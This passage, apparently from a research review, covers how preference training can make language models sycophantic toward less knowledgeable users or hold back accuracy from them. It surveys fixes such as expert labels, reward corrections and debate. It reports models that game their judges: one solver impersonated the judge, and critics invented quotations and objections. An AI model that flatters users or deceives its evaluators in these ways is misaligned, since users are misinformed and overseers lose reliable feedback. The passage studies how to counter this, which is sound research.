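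Human raters' mistakes don't explain the rise in OLMo-3. Half of its main preference data paired an answer from Qwen3-32B with one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and simply labelled the larger model's answer as better. Blank and colleagues found only 11 conversations in the dataset in which a user corrected a fact, and the assistant didn't wrongly give way in any of them. But the larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give way as the smaller one.

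Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving way predicted the trained model's rate well (*R*² = 0.76). This follows from how DPO works, because when one model's answers are always preferred, a reward that fits those preferences will favour whatever that model is more likely than the other to write. The trained model gave way 35% of the time when the large model's answers were the preferred ones, and 0.6% of the time when the labels were reversed. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone had less than half the effect of DPO.

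The model that writes the preferred answers is a third possible source of sandbagging. If it treats less educated users worse, preference training might pass that on even when every labelled answer is accurate. A difference that first appeared at the preference stage would therefore not be enough to show that uninformed raters caused it.

### The missing experiment

The most direct test would measure how accuracy varies with the user's apparent education at every training stage of one open model. Tülu-3 would suit this test, since its base model and later checkpoints are public. Researchers could reuse the misconception questions proposed earlier for testing current models. At each checkpoint, they would compare the probabilities the model assigns to a true and a false answer and calculate *L*.

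If *L* is clearly positive in the base model and stays about the same through preference training, imitation explains the difference. If it first appears during supervised fine-tuning, it probably comes from the example answers. A rise during preference training would mean the reward favours different answers for different users. In the earlier example with a cue that is right 80% of the time, preference training would raise *L* by about 3, which should be easy to detect.

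The comparison would need to account for prompt format, because base models do not naturally answer as assistants. Yao and colleagues ran every model both as plain text and inside a chat template. The template changed few of their conclusions, but it reordered the sources for Qwen2.5's base model. Running both formats at every stage would show whether a change in *L* came from training or from the prompt format.

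Public checkpoints could show when the difference appears, but not whether human raters caused it. Language models chose or generated the preference pairs for both Tülu-3 and OLMo-3, so if we found no rise in *L*, we would learn little about the effect of training on real novices' approval. Testing that effect would require preference-training the same fine-tuned checkpoint twice on the same pairs of answers, once with author-coupled labels and once with independent labels. Any difference in *L* between the two models would have to come from the labels, because both would have picked up the same habits from pretraining and from whichever model wrote the answers.

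## Expert labels and corrections to the reward

If training on novices' approval teaches a model to mislead novices, an obvious remedy is to hire raters who know the subject. In the knuckle-question example, labels from experts alone would give the true answer a reward gap of +2.20 on every prompt, however the user writes. Even a minority of expert labels would help, since the gap on novice-looking prompts turns positive once experts supply more than about 27% of the labels for those prompts.

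### How a specialist dataset is made

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open Nvidia dataset of 40,476 pairs of answers, mostly to prompts that real people had sent to chatbots. Raters of science and engineering questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of answers in languages other than English had to be fluent in them. Three to five people judged each pair and gave short reasons. They could search the web but not consult a language model. The researchers then kept the three judgements that agreed best for each pair, and dropped the pair if those three still differed widely.

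This filter removes careless labels, but it can also remove correct ones. If one of five specialists spots an error that the other four miss, the filter discards the only correct label.

Expert coverage is also limited. Science and engineering make up 12% of the pairs, and 46% went to general raters who needed no special qualification. Sending prompts to different raters by topic could also recreate the link between a prompt's vocabulary and its rater's knowledge. On a question about tax, a chemist is no more an expert than the graduates in Wu and Aji's study, who preferred a long answer with a minor error to a short correct one.

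Specialists are also expensive. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images, needed experts in 30 academic subjects. Its developers called finding them a key challenge and offered $250 an hour. At that rate, three labels for each of HelpSteer3's 4,918 science and engineering pairs would cost about $920,000 if each judgement took 15 minutes, the quickest pace among Xu and colleagues' specialists.

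### What specialist labels improved

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on several datasets, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model each time. The model trained on HelpSteer3's general, science and code pairs scored 73.7% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A model trained on the previous version of the dataset scored 68.6%. Training a policy against the new reward model raised the policy's score on Arena Hard, a test of general chat quality, from 62.4 to 87.0. The researchers did not report how truthful the policy was.

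Subject knowledge probably did not produce these gains. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, a reward model trained only on the science and engineering pairs scored 63.0%, and one trained only on the general pairs scored 63.6%. Their scores were also close, at 70.9% and 71.9%, on the chat section of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is a copy of the right one with an error inserted. The science set had about a quarter as many pairs, so each specialist label may have helped more, but the two sets also covered different topics.

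The model trained on the multilingual pairs, whose raters qualified through their language skills, scored highest on that chat section, at 86.2%. The main reason seems to be that it was less swayed by length. The model trained on general, science and code pairs preferred a concise correct answer to a concise wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. For the multilingual model, the figure fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Specialists had judged more than 40% of the other model's training pairs, but that evidently wasn't enough to remove its preference for longer answers.

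Rating instructions can also keep a specialist's knowledge out of the reward. The code raters had to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their labels scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, where only correctness counts and guessing would give 50%.

Experts may still favour agreeable answers, since a rater who knows the facts can still like a supportive tone. HelpSteer3 did not test whether they do.

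No published trial appears to have trained models on expert and ordinary labels for the same answers and then compared the models' truthfulness. The nearest is *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which trained one 13-billion-parameter model on 14 preference datasets. Datasets labelled by language models generally produced better results than those labelled by people, especially on truthfulness, but the datasets also differed in their prompts and answers. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters, so only the highest-quality human labels can improve them further. For a cleaner trial, researchers could train one reward model on the labels from MultiPref's crowdworkers and another on those from its experts, then compare the reward gaps on common misconceptions.

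### Separating the rater from the user

Independent labelling is cheaper, since it only requires giving each prompt to someone other than its writer. The rater's mistakes should then no longer be linked to the user's spelling, but nobody appears to have tested this, or the related conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, in a controlled comparison. Raters would still make mistakes, as the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' study did, although they had not written the prompts they judged.

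An outside rater may also misjudge what the user needed. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared writers' own accounts of their emotions with other people's readings of the same text and found that the readers were often wrong. Readers who were demographically similar to the writer did better. Matching raters to users by knowledge might likewise help them judge whether an explanation is clear, but it would restore the link between the user's knowledge and the rating, which independent labelling is meant to break. A developer could instead ask users whether they understood the answer and ask someone else whether it was true.

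Another option is to record who judged each answer and give that information to the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version with one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and the model had to say whether it was right. Wrongly agreeing earned between half and one and a half times the reward for a correct rejection, and the prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers set the stated suggestibility to zero, a value the model had never seen. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. The method worked in six of nine runs and failed in the other three.

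A reward model could use a label such as "judged by a specialist" in the same way. It would learn separate gaps for expert and novice raters, and the developer would then train the policy with the label always set to expert. This would work only if experts had judged some novices' prompts. Under author-coupled labelling they never do, so the data would not show whether the larger gap came from the expert rater or from the expert's way of writing. Harris and colleagues did not test this.

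### Making the reward ignore the cue

A developer who already has labels can try to stop the reward model from using the user's apparent competence as a cue. The simplest way is to rewrite each prompt to make its author seem more or less knowledgeable, then attach the same answers and labels to both versions, so that apparent competence no longer helps predict the labels.

In the worked example, everyone receives the true answer 87% of the time, the same as with no cue. That is more often than before for novices and less often for experts. Users receive the true answer more often than not only if the raters' average opinion favours it.

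Methods from research on causality try to achieve the same independence without rewritten prompts. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Bradley-Terry}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(r \mid Z=0),\; P(r \mid Z=1)\big).$$

Here *Z* is a factor that should not affect the reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. The penalty is zero when scores have the same distribution for both values of *Z*.

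To test the method on sycophancy, the researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and of the rejected answer in the other 20%. They report that the penalty reduced the bias this caused. But a competence cue is in the prompt, not the answer, and there the penalty could fail completely. Suppose a reward model gives the truth 1 and the myth 0 when the user seems expert, and the reverse when the user seems a novice. Each group's scores are then half ones and half zeros, so the penalty is zero even though the preference has flipped. A second version of the penalty compares preferred answers only with preferred answers, and rejected with rejected. It would largely miss the problem too, because the preferred answer to a novice's prompt is usually the myth. The researchers note that equal distributions are necessary for a reward that ignores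 *Z*, but not sufficient.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, change the answers instead. A language model rewrites an answer to make it worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the original. Other training pairs put two answers under an unrelated question and label them a tie, which discourages the reward model from relying on style. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%. For the knuckles question, it would create pairs in which the myth is always the rejected answer, whatever the prompt looks like. The labels would then depend on the rewriting model's accuracy rather than the raters' knowledge. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* also reports that separating relevant from irrelevant features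 made rewards less sensitive to length and to sycophantic cues. None of these studies varied how knowledgeable the user seemed.

### Matching the answers to two users

Demir and colleagues correct the policy's training rather than the reward model. Their roughly 2,500 pairs of prompts differ in race or gender, and they marked the pairs where this difference should not affect the answer. In their most successful method, the policy answers both prompts, and a program swaps words such as "he" and "she" so that both sets of answers refer to the same person. The reward model scores both sets under the same prompt, which removes any constant shift in its scores, and training reduces the difference between the two average scores.

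Over 1,000 training steps, this method reached about the same general reward as ordinary training and received the best ratings for treating the two groups alike. It and the three alternatives the researchers tried all slowed the growth of bias but did not stop it. When the researchers mixed in prompts where race or gender mattered and applied the correction only to the other prompts, the quality of the answers did not decline.

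The user's competence would be harder to handle this way. A program can replace "he" with "she", but no simple rule turns an answer for a rheumatologist into one for a novice without changing its content. A plain answer may also deserve a low score when a specialist asks, so the correction would push both answers towards the same vocabulary and depth. A reward that ignores the user has the same drawback, because it cannot favour plain words for one person and technical terms for another.

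### A separate score for truth

One way to keep useful changes of form is to split the reward:

$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y) = s(x,y) + w\,t(q,y).$$

The style score *s* receives the whole prompt *x*. The truth score *t* receives only the answer and *q*, the question without spelling mistakes or biographical details. The weight *w* sets how much truth counts. The developer would need to train *s* on pairs of equally accurate answers, or *s* could learn novices' preference for the myth. Adding a truth bonus to an ordinary reward is a weaker fix. In the worked example, a bonus of 1 would raise the novices' gap from −0.62 to +0.38 and their share of true answers from 40% to 83%, but the experts' gap would still be 2.8 larger than the novices'.

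Developers already collect separate scores for correctness. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier Nvidia dataset, about 200 people rated answers for correctness, complexity and verbosity as well as overall helpfulness. But asking ordinary raters about accuracy separately is not enough. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers did this and rated short answers with major errors almost as accurate as correct ones. The truth score would have to come from experts or an external check.

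Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) divide the reward much further in *From Constitutions to Control*. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 separately scored criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. The total reward is a weighted sum of the scores, with initial weights fitted to a language model's rankings of answers. For Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution used to guide those rankings discourages sycophancy. A developer could spot this mistake in the list of weights and reverse it, which is impossible with an ordinary reward model.

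A grader scored sycophancy by comparing the model's answer with fresh answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion. The researchers used the reward, corrected with a penalty for sycophancy, to choose answers for fine-tuning. Heavier penalties greatly reduced how much a model's rating of a text depended on whether the user liked it, even for a type of text absent from training. Some dependence remained, partly because the grading was imprecise. The same comparison could detect sandbagging if the developer removed the cue about the user's competence instead of the opinion and the grader compared only the claims in the answers.

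A limited list of criteria can also block biases that nobody has identified. When Gaebler and colleagues added gender stereotypes to the preference labels, ordinary reward models passed them on to the trained policy, while the criteria-based reward mostly did not. Its criteria covered whether people were treated differently by gender but not which gender benefited, so it could learn little of the stereotype. A reward with criteria for factual errors and clarity, but none for familiarity, might similarly learn less from novices' approval of myths. However, answers in these experiments were chosen from a fixed set, and reinforcement learning might find ways to exploit the graders.

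### Penalising agreement

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, look for signs of sycophancy inside the reward model. They trained a linear probe on its activations to produce a sycophancy score *S*, then subtracted a multiple of that score from the original reward:

$$\hat r = r - \lambda S.$$

A chat model wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and the researchers kept the comment with the highest reward. Choosing from more comments made the feedback depend more on whether the user had said they liked the poem when the original reward was used, and less when the corrected reward was used. The method needs access to the reward model's activations, and the researchers caution that probes can be brittle. Judging a poem is a matter of taste, so the test cannot show whether the corrected reward makes factual answers more accurate.

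Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. They subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses the user's false belief. With β as the constant in the training objective, the penalty for a given prompt is

$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where *m*₁ is the average of *e* to the power *r*/β over the starting model's agreeing answers, and *m*₀ is the same average over its other answers. If agreeing answers have no advantage, the penalty is zero and ordinary training goes ahead unchanged.

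The correction keeps training from making the model less accurate, but it doesn't make the model more accurate than it was before. If a novice states the myth about knuckles and the only two answers have a gap of −0.62, a penalty of 0.62 brings the gap to zero. The model then gives the true answer 70% of the time, as it did before training. Calculating a penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all of them. It does not test either version.

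Both versions need a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because an answer can endorse a belief through its selection of facts. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors. The developer must also know which users are wrong, since a penalty on all agreement would punish answers that confirm a true belief. The bare question about knuckles states no belief, so an agreement penalty would do little to reduce user-dependent sandbagging unless the detector could infer which myth the user probably believes.

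### Checking answers without a rater

Automatic checks, already common for code and mathematics, avoid the problem by replacing human judgment. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) extends the idea to longer prose by estimating how truthful each claim in an answer is, either by checking it against reference texts or by using the model's own confidence. The answer with the higher average score becomes the preferred one, without any human label.

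Reference texts should work well for the knuckles question, since medical sources address it directly. Relying on a model's confidence is riskier, because a model may be confident about a popular myth. Averaging over claims also misses omissions, so an answer about hand stretches that never mentions arthritis could get a perfect score. For many questions people ask, such as whether to leave a job, no reference text gives the answer.

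### Feedback after the consequences

People can sometimes judge advice better once they have followed it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants to advise customers who wanted a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. Only the assistant had the full product details. A language model playing the customer judged the advice immediately in ordinary training, but in the alternative it did so only after choosing whether to buy and learning whether the product met the requirement. Exaggerated claims could not change whether the product met it.

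Two hundred people then tried assistants trained in one of these two ways. Utility was −1 if they bought a product that failed the requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
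| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they found out what they had bought, and then they preferred the second. The second assistant also did better on TruthfulQA, although its training covered only shopping. The difference on a separate sycophancy test was small (66.7% against 70.0%, with 68.5% before training).

Delayed feedback is promising for less knowledgeable users because it makes up for expertise they lack. A customer who knows nothing about televisions can still tell that the picture is not 8K. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of consequences would need a more elaborate simulation.

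Medical myths are a harder case, because experience may seem to confirm them. Someone who believes that cracking their knuckles causes arthritis, stops doing it and stays healthy has good reason to think the advice was right. A simulation could correct this impression only if the simulator contained the information that the habit is harmless, and a developer who had such a simulator could use it to label the answers directly.

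## Labels made with the help of debate or critique

A developer who cannot hire a specialist for every prompt, or wait to see how the advice turned out, could use debate or critique to help ordinary raters judge better. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge picks the winner. More simply, one model can write a critique of an answer for the rater to read before deciding. Both methods are meant to supply objections the rater would have missed.

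### How a debate becomes a label

Suppose two models debate whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The model defending this myth argues that every crack grinds the joint surfaces together and wears them down over decades. Its opponent replies that the sound comes from gas in the fluid around the joint, and that researchers who compared habitual knuckle crackers with other people did not find more arthritis among the crackers. The first model objects that the studies were small. The opponent answers that this may be a reason for doubt but is no reason to believe the myth, and challenges the first model to cite a study that supports it, which it cannot do. Even a judge who knows little anatomy and has believed the myth since childhood can see that only one side has offered evidence.

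The developer then uses the judge's choice as an ordinary preference label, and the reward model does not need to see the debate.

The developer can also reward the debaters directly for winning, as *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed. Each model states an answer and defends it in short turns, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Because people are too slow to judge every debate, a model trained on their verdicts judges most of them. After training, the model can give users its answer without the debate.

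### Why the truth might win

Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar must keep their whole story consistent with the evidence, while the opponent only needs to find one flaw that the judge can recognise. If the claim is true, the best way to beat an equally able opponent is to give the true answer from the start.

They illustrate the idea with prime numbers. Suppose a debater states how many primes there are below about a million, and the judge can only add and test one number at a time. The debater must also say how many of those primes lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent points to it. The debater then splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats until a single number remains after about 20 rounds. By testing that number, the judge can detect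 a false total despite being unable to count the primes.

Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With perfect players and enough rounds, a judge limited to polynomial time (a standard definition of feasible computation) can settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who only checks a finished answer can settle problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

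Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. A small neural network identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When an honest and a dishonest player each committed to a label and took turns revealing pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images.

The argument depends on several assumptions. The debaters must be about equally capable, which a developer can arrange by using two copies of one model. Training must also settle near the best strategy. Irving and colleagues describe how it might cycle instead, with both models becoming honest, forgetting how to expose lies, and then finding that lying works again. Most importantly for novice judges, the judge must be open to a good refutation. Irving and colleagues ask whether any argument would convince a judge who already believes the lie.

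### Judges who could not read the story

The early experiments with language gave the judge less knowledge than the debaters by hiding a text from the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) used difficult questions about science fiction stories. The human debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, could read the story and quote short passages. The judges saw only the arguments and quotations.

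For comparison, other judges questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. This arrangement, called consultancy, is a worst-case imitation of ordinary preference training, in which nobody challenges what the model says. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate had no advantage, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at finding useful quotations and at defending wrong answers.

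*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from model debaters on the same kind of question. The debaters could use a tool that checked quotations against the story.

| Help given to the judge | Model judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

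Khan and colleagues also tested the objection that rewarding models for winning would make them better liars. They made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. Judges became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were, because the extra skill helped the honest side more. This is good evidence for debate over one-sided argument, though picking the best of 16 attempts is a much weaker push toward persuasiveness than a full training run.

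Some of the benefit probably came from the quotations, which gave judges information about a story they had not read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker models as judges. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate in these tests was not significantly better than asking the weak judge for an answer directly when nothing was hidden from the judge.

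The question about knuckles falls between the two kinds of task. The novice can learn from the debaters, who know facts the novice lacks. But unless the developer adds a tool that checks medical sources, the novice cannot tell a real study from an invented one.

### Training on the verdicts

The experiments described so far tested whether debate helps judges. A developer also needs to know whether training a model on the judges' verdicts makes it more accurate.

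*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained a Llama model to debate against itself about the hidden stories, using a version of direct preference optimisation. Judges became about 4% more accurate. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that an earlier model judge had believed consultants about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it was. The team therefore trained a better calibrated judge. Debate was still the only method that improved accuracy significantly as the models became better at arguing.

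In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers themselves improve. One model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family acted as both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic that argued the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of these verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

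Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed close to its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

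The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, its critiques became very long and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit fixed this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, the critic learned to quibble with them, since only objections earned a reward. It also invented quotations when the judge was weakened.

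Two other studies from 2026 had similar results. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues found that debate training made the solver more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) imitated training by choosing the best of several attempts. Adding a critique made the final answers more accurate, but optimising the critic brought little further improvement.

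These results are encouraging for mathematics, where a judge can rework the disputed step. Invented objections will probably mislead novice judges more often on medical questions, because a novice cannot redo a clinical study.

### Critique without a debate

A single critique takes less work than a debate and may give most of the benefit. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues showed raters a model's criticisms of model-written answers. Raters found faults on 78% of inputs with the criticisms and 54% without them, and their average rating of the answers fell from 5.6 to 4.9.

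This help may be more useful to careless raters than to ignorant ones. Most of the extra faults were minor, and the increase was larger for missing content than for inaccuracy. The critic was trained on criticisms written by the same pool of raters, so it mainly pointed out things they could already recognise. It might have alerted Wu and Aji's crowdworkers to the ten cups of coffee, but a critic trained this way would be less likely to detect a mistake about blood thinners that the raters who wrote its training criticisms had missed.

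In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's solutions. In each of five pairings, the stronger model solved programming or logic problems and also acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree with the solution. The weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They scored judges by macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything.

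Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critique instead of checking it. Researchers reviewed some of one such judge's correct verdicts and found that it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those made without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those made with one. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the first critique.

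Critics also raise false alarms. Elasky and colleagues note that earlier critics, including those that McAleese and colleagues built in 2024 to find bugs in code, sometimes invented problems. A rater who believes an invented problem may reject a true answer, and the reward model learns from that mistake. In Elasky and colleagues' own experiments, critics more often approved a wrong solution than objected to a right one. But nobody had trained those critics to win, and the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment became more likely to object once training rewarded it for doing so. A developer should therefore count both the errors a critic catches and the true answers it causes raters to reject.

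### Whether help narrows the gap

If debate raised novices' preference for the true answer in the worked example from 35% to 55%, their reward gap would rise from −0.62 to +0.20. With the same starting model and optimisation strength, 78% of answers to novices would be true after training, compared with 40% without debate.

The reward would still depend on who was asking. If debate also raised the experts from 90% to 95%, the difference between the two groups' reward gaps, *D*, would fall only from 2.8 to 2.7. Raising both groups can therefore stop training from favouring the myth, even if it does not bring the groups closer together.

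Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, came closest to testing this with people. They asked participants which of two general statements about one of ten scientific and technological developments was true, for example that supersonic aircraft had existed or that they never had. Participants then chose between two more specific claims, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers also ran the experiment with models as judges, each given a true or false belief in its system prompt.

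In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues ran a similar test with claims about COVID-19, comparing people who held mainstream scientific views with people who were sceptical of those views. The last column of the table converts each group's accuracy into the reward gap that would fit its choices if they were used as labels.

| Judges | Prior belief | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Implied reward gap |
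|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Carro and colleagues) | True | 61.7% | 70.2% | +0.48 → +0.86 |
| People (Carro and colleagues) | False | 20.0% | 44.4% | −1.39 → −0.22 |
| People (Rahman and colleagues) | Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | +0.58 → +0.90 |
| People (Rahman and colleagues) | Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | +0.49 → +0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | True | 91.4% | 93.4% | +2.36 → +2.65 |
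| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | False | 13.1% | 8.1% | −1.89 → −2.43 |

Debate narrowed the gap between Carro and colleagues' two groups from 42 percentage points to 26. But people with a false belief still chose the wrong claim more than half the time, so training on their verdicts would favour that claim. The groups were small, with 47 and 45 people, and the improvement was statistically significant overall but not in either group alone.

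Accuracy also improved among participants with true beliefs. If the debate had simply confused people into guessing, that group would have become less accurate, while those with false beliefs would still have moved towards 50%. The evidence is weaker for another set of participants, who read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related one. Their accuracy was 48% among those with a false belief and 71% among those with a true one, compared with 31% and 73% on the first claim before the debate. More guessing could explain much of that change.

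One-sided argument, called consultancy, did not help. People with a false belief were right 38% of the time before it and 34% after, but average confidence across both groups rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Rahman and colleagues found equal gains in both groups, but their sceptics were nearly as accurate as the others to begin with, so there was hardly any gap to narrow. Their study shows that debate can help people with unorthodox views, but it provides little evidence about people who are wrong much more often.

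With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate widened the gap. Results for other models varied. Gemini 2.5 Pro, when told to hold a false belief, improved from 4% to 20%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%. Telling a model to hold a belief is a poor substitute for a real belief. The same prompt also told the models to change their minds if given strong reasons, so some of these results may reflect how each model weighed conflicting instructions. Still, a developer who replaces human judges with models cannot assume that debate will correct the models' errors.

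Other findings suggest that debate may help better judges more. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues staged debates on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and found that judges with greater general ability did better. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed an earlier success of a simpler form of assistance. They point to a strategy that novices cannot use, answering the question from one's own knowledge.

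No published study appears to have shown the same debates about common misconceptions to specialists and novices. Carro and colleagues sorted people by what they believed, and a person can hold a true belief without knowing much about the subject. A direct test would also record how often debate persuades specialists who start with the right answer to switch to a wrong one.

### Arguments too long to follow and misconceptions that judges share

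A dishonest debater may give an argument with so many steps that nobody can find the faulty one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge where the error is.

*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a theoretical answer. According to the summary in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the honest side can win with computing resources comparable to its opponent's if the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in judging the steps do not overturn the conclusion. The guarantee applies to idealised players, and a complicated medical argument may not be stable. The knuckles question is less of a problem because the case for the true answer is short.

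Misconceptions that the judges share are more serious here. The early experiments largely avoided them by using fictional stories. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Even so, in 29% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the dishonest side had exploited a false intuition.

Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to better judges, or teaching people to judge well. In Carro and colleagues' data, majority votes by groups of three who had read the same debate were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. But voting helps only when individual judges are right more often than wrong. If three independent judges each have a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right 57% of the time. If each has a 44% chance, which is the figure for people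 with a false belief, the majority is right 42% of the time. A panel of novices could therefore make the label worse, so the developer would need to include people who do not share the misconception.

The debaters could also learn to exploit a particular judge's misconceptions. Carro and colleagues did not tell their debaters what the judge believed, but under author-coupled labelling, a debater could infer from the prompt's spelling and vocabulary which argument was likely to work.

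### Users' own votes

Debate at the labelling stage does not correct the ratings that people give a live chatbot. A user who clicks thumbs-up has seen one answer and no objection to it. A reward based on those votes, like the one OpenAI added in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, can bring back the error that debate removed.

In the worked example, suppose the reward gap for novices is +0.20 with debate-assisted labels and −0.62 with their unassisted votes. If the developer adds the vote-based reward to the debate-based one with a weight of *w*, the combined gap is 0.20 − 0.62*w*, which is negative once *w* exceeds about a third. To avoid this, the developer could show users a critique before they vote.
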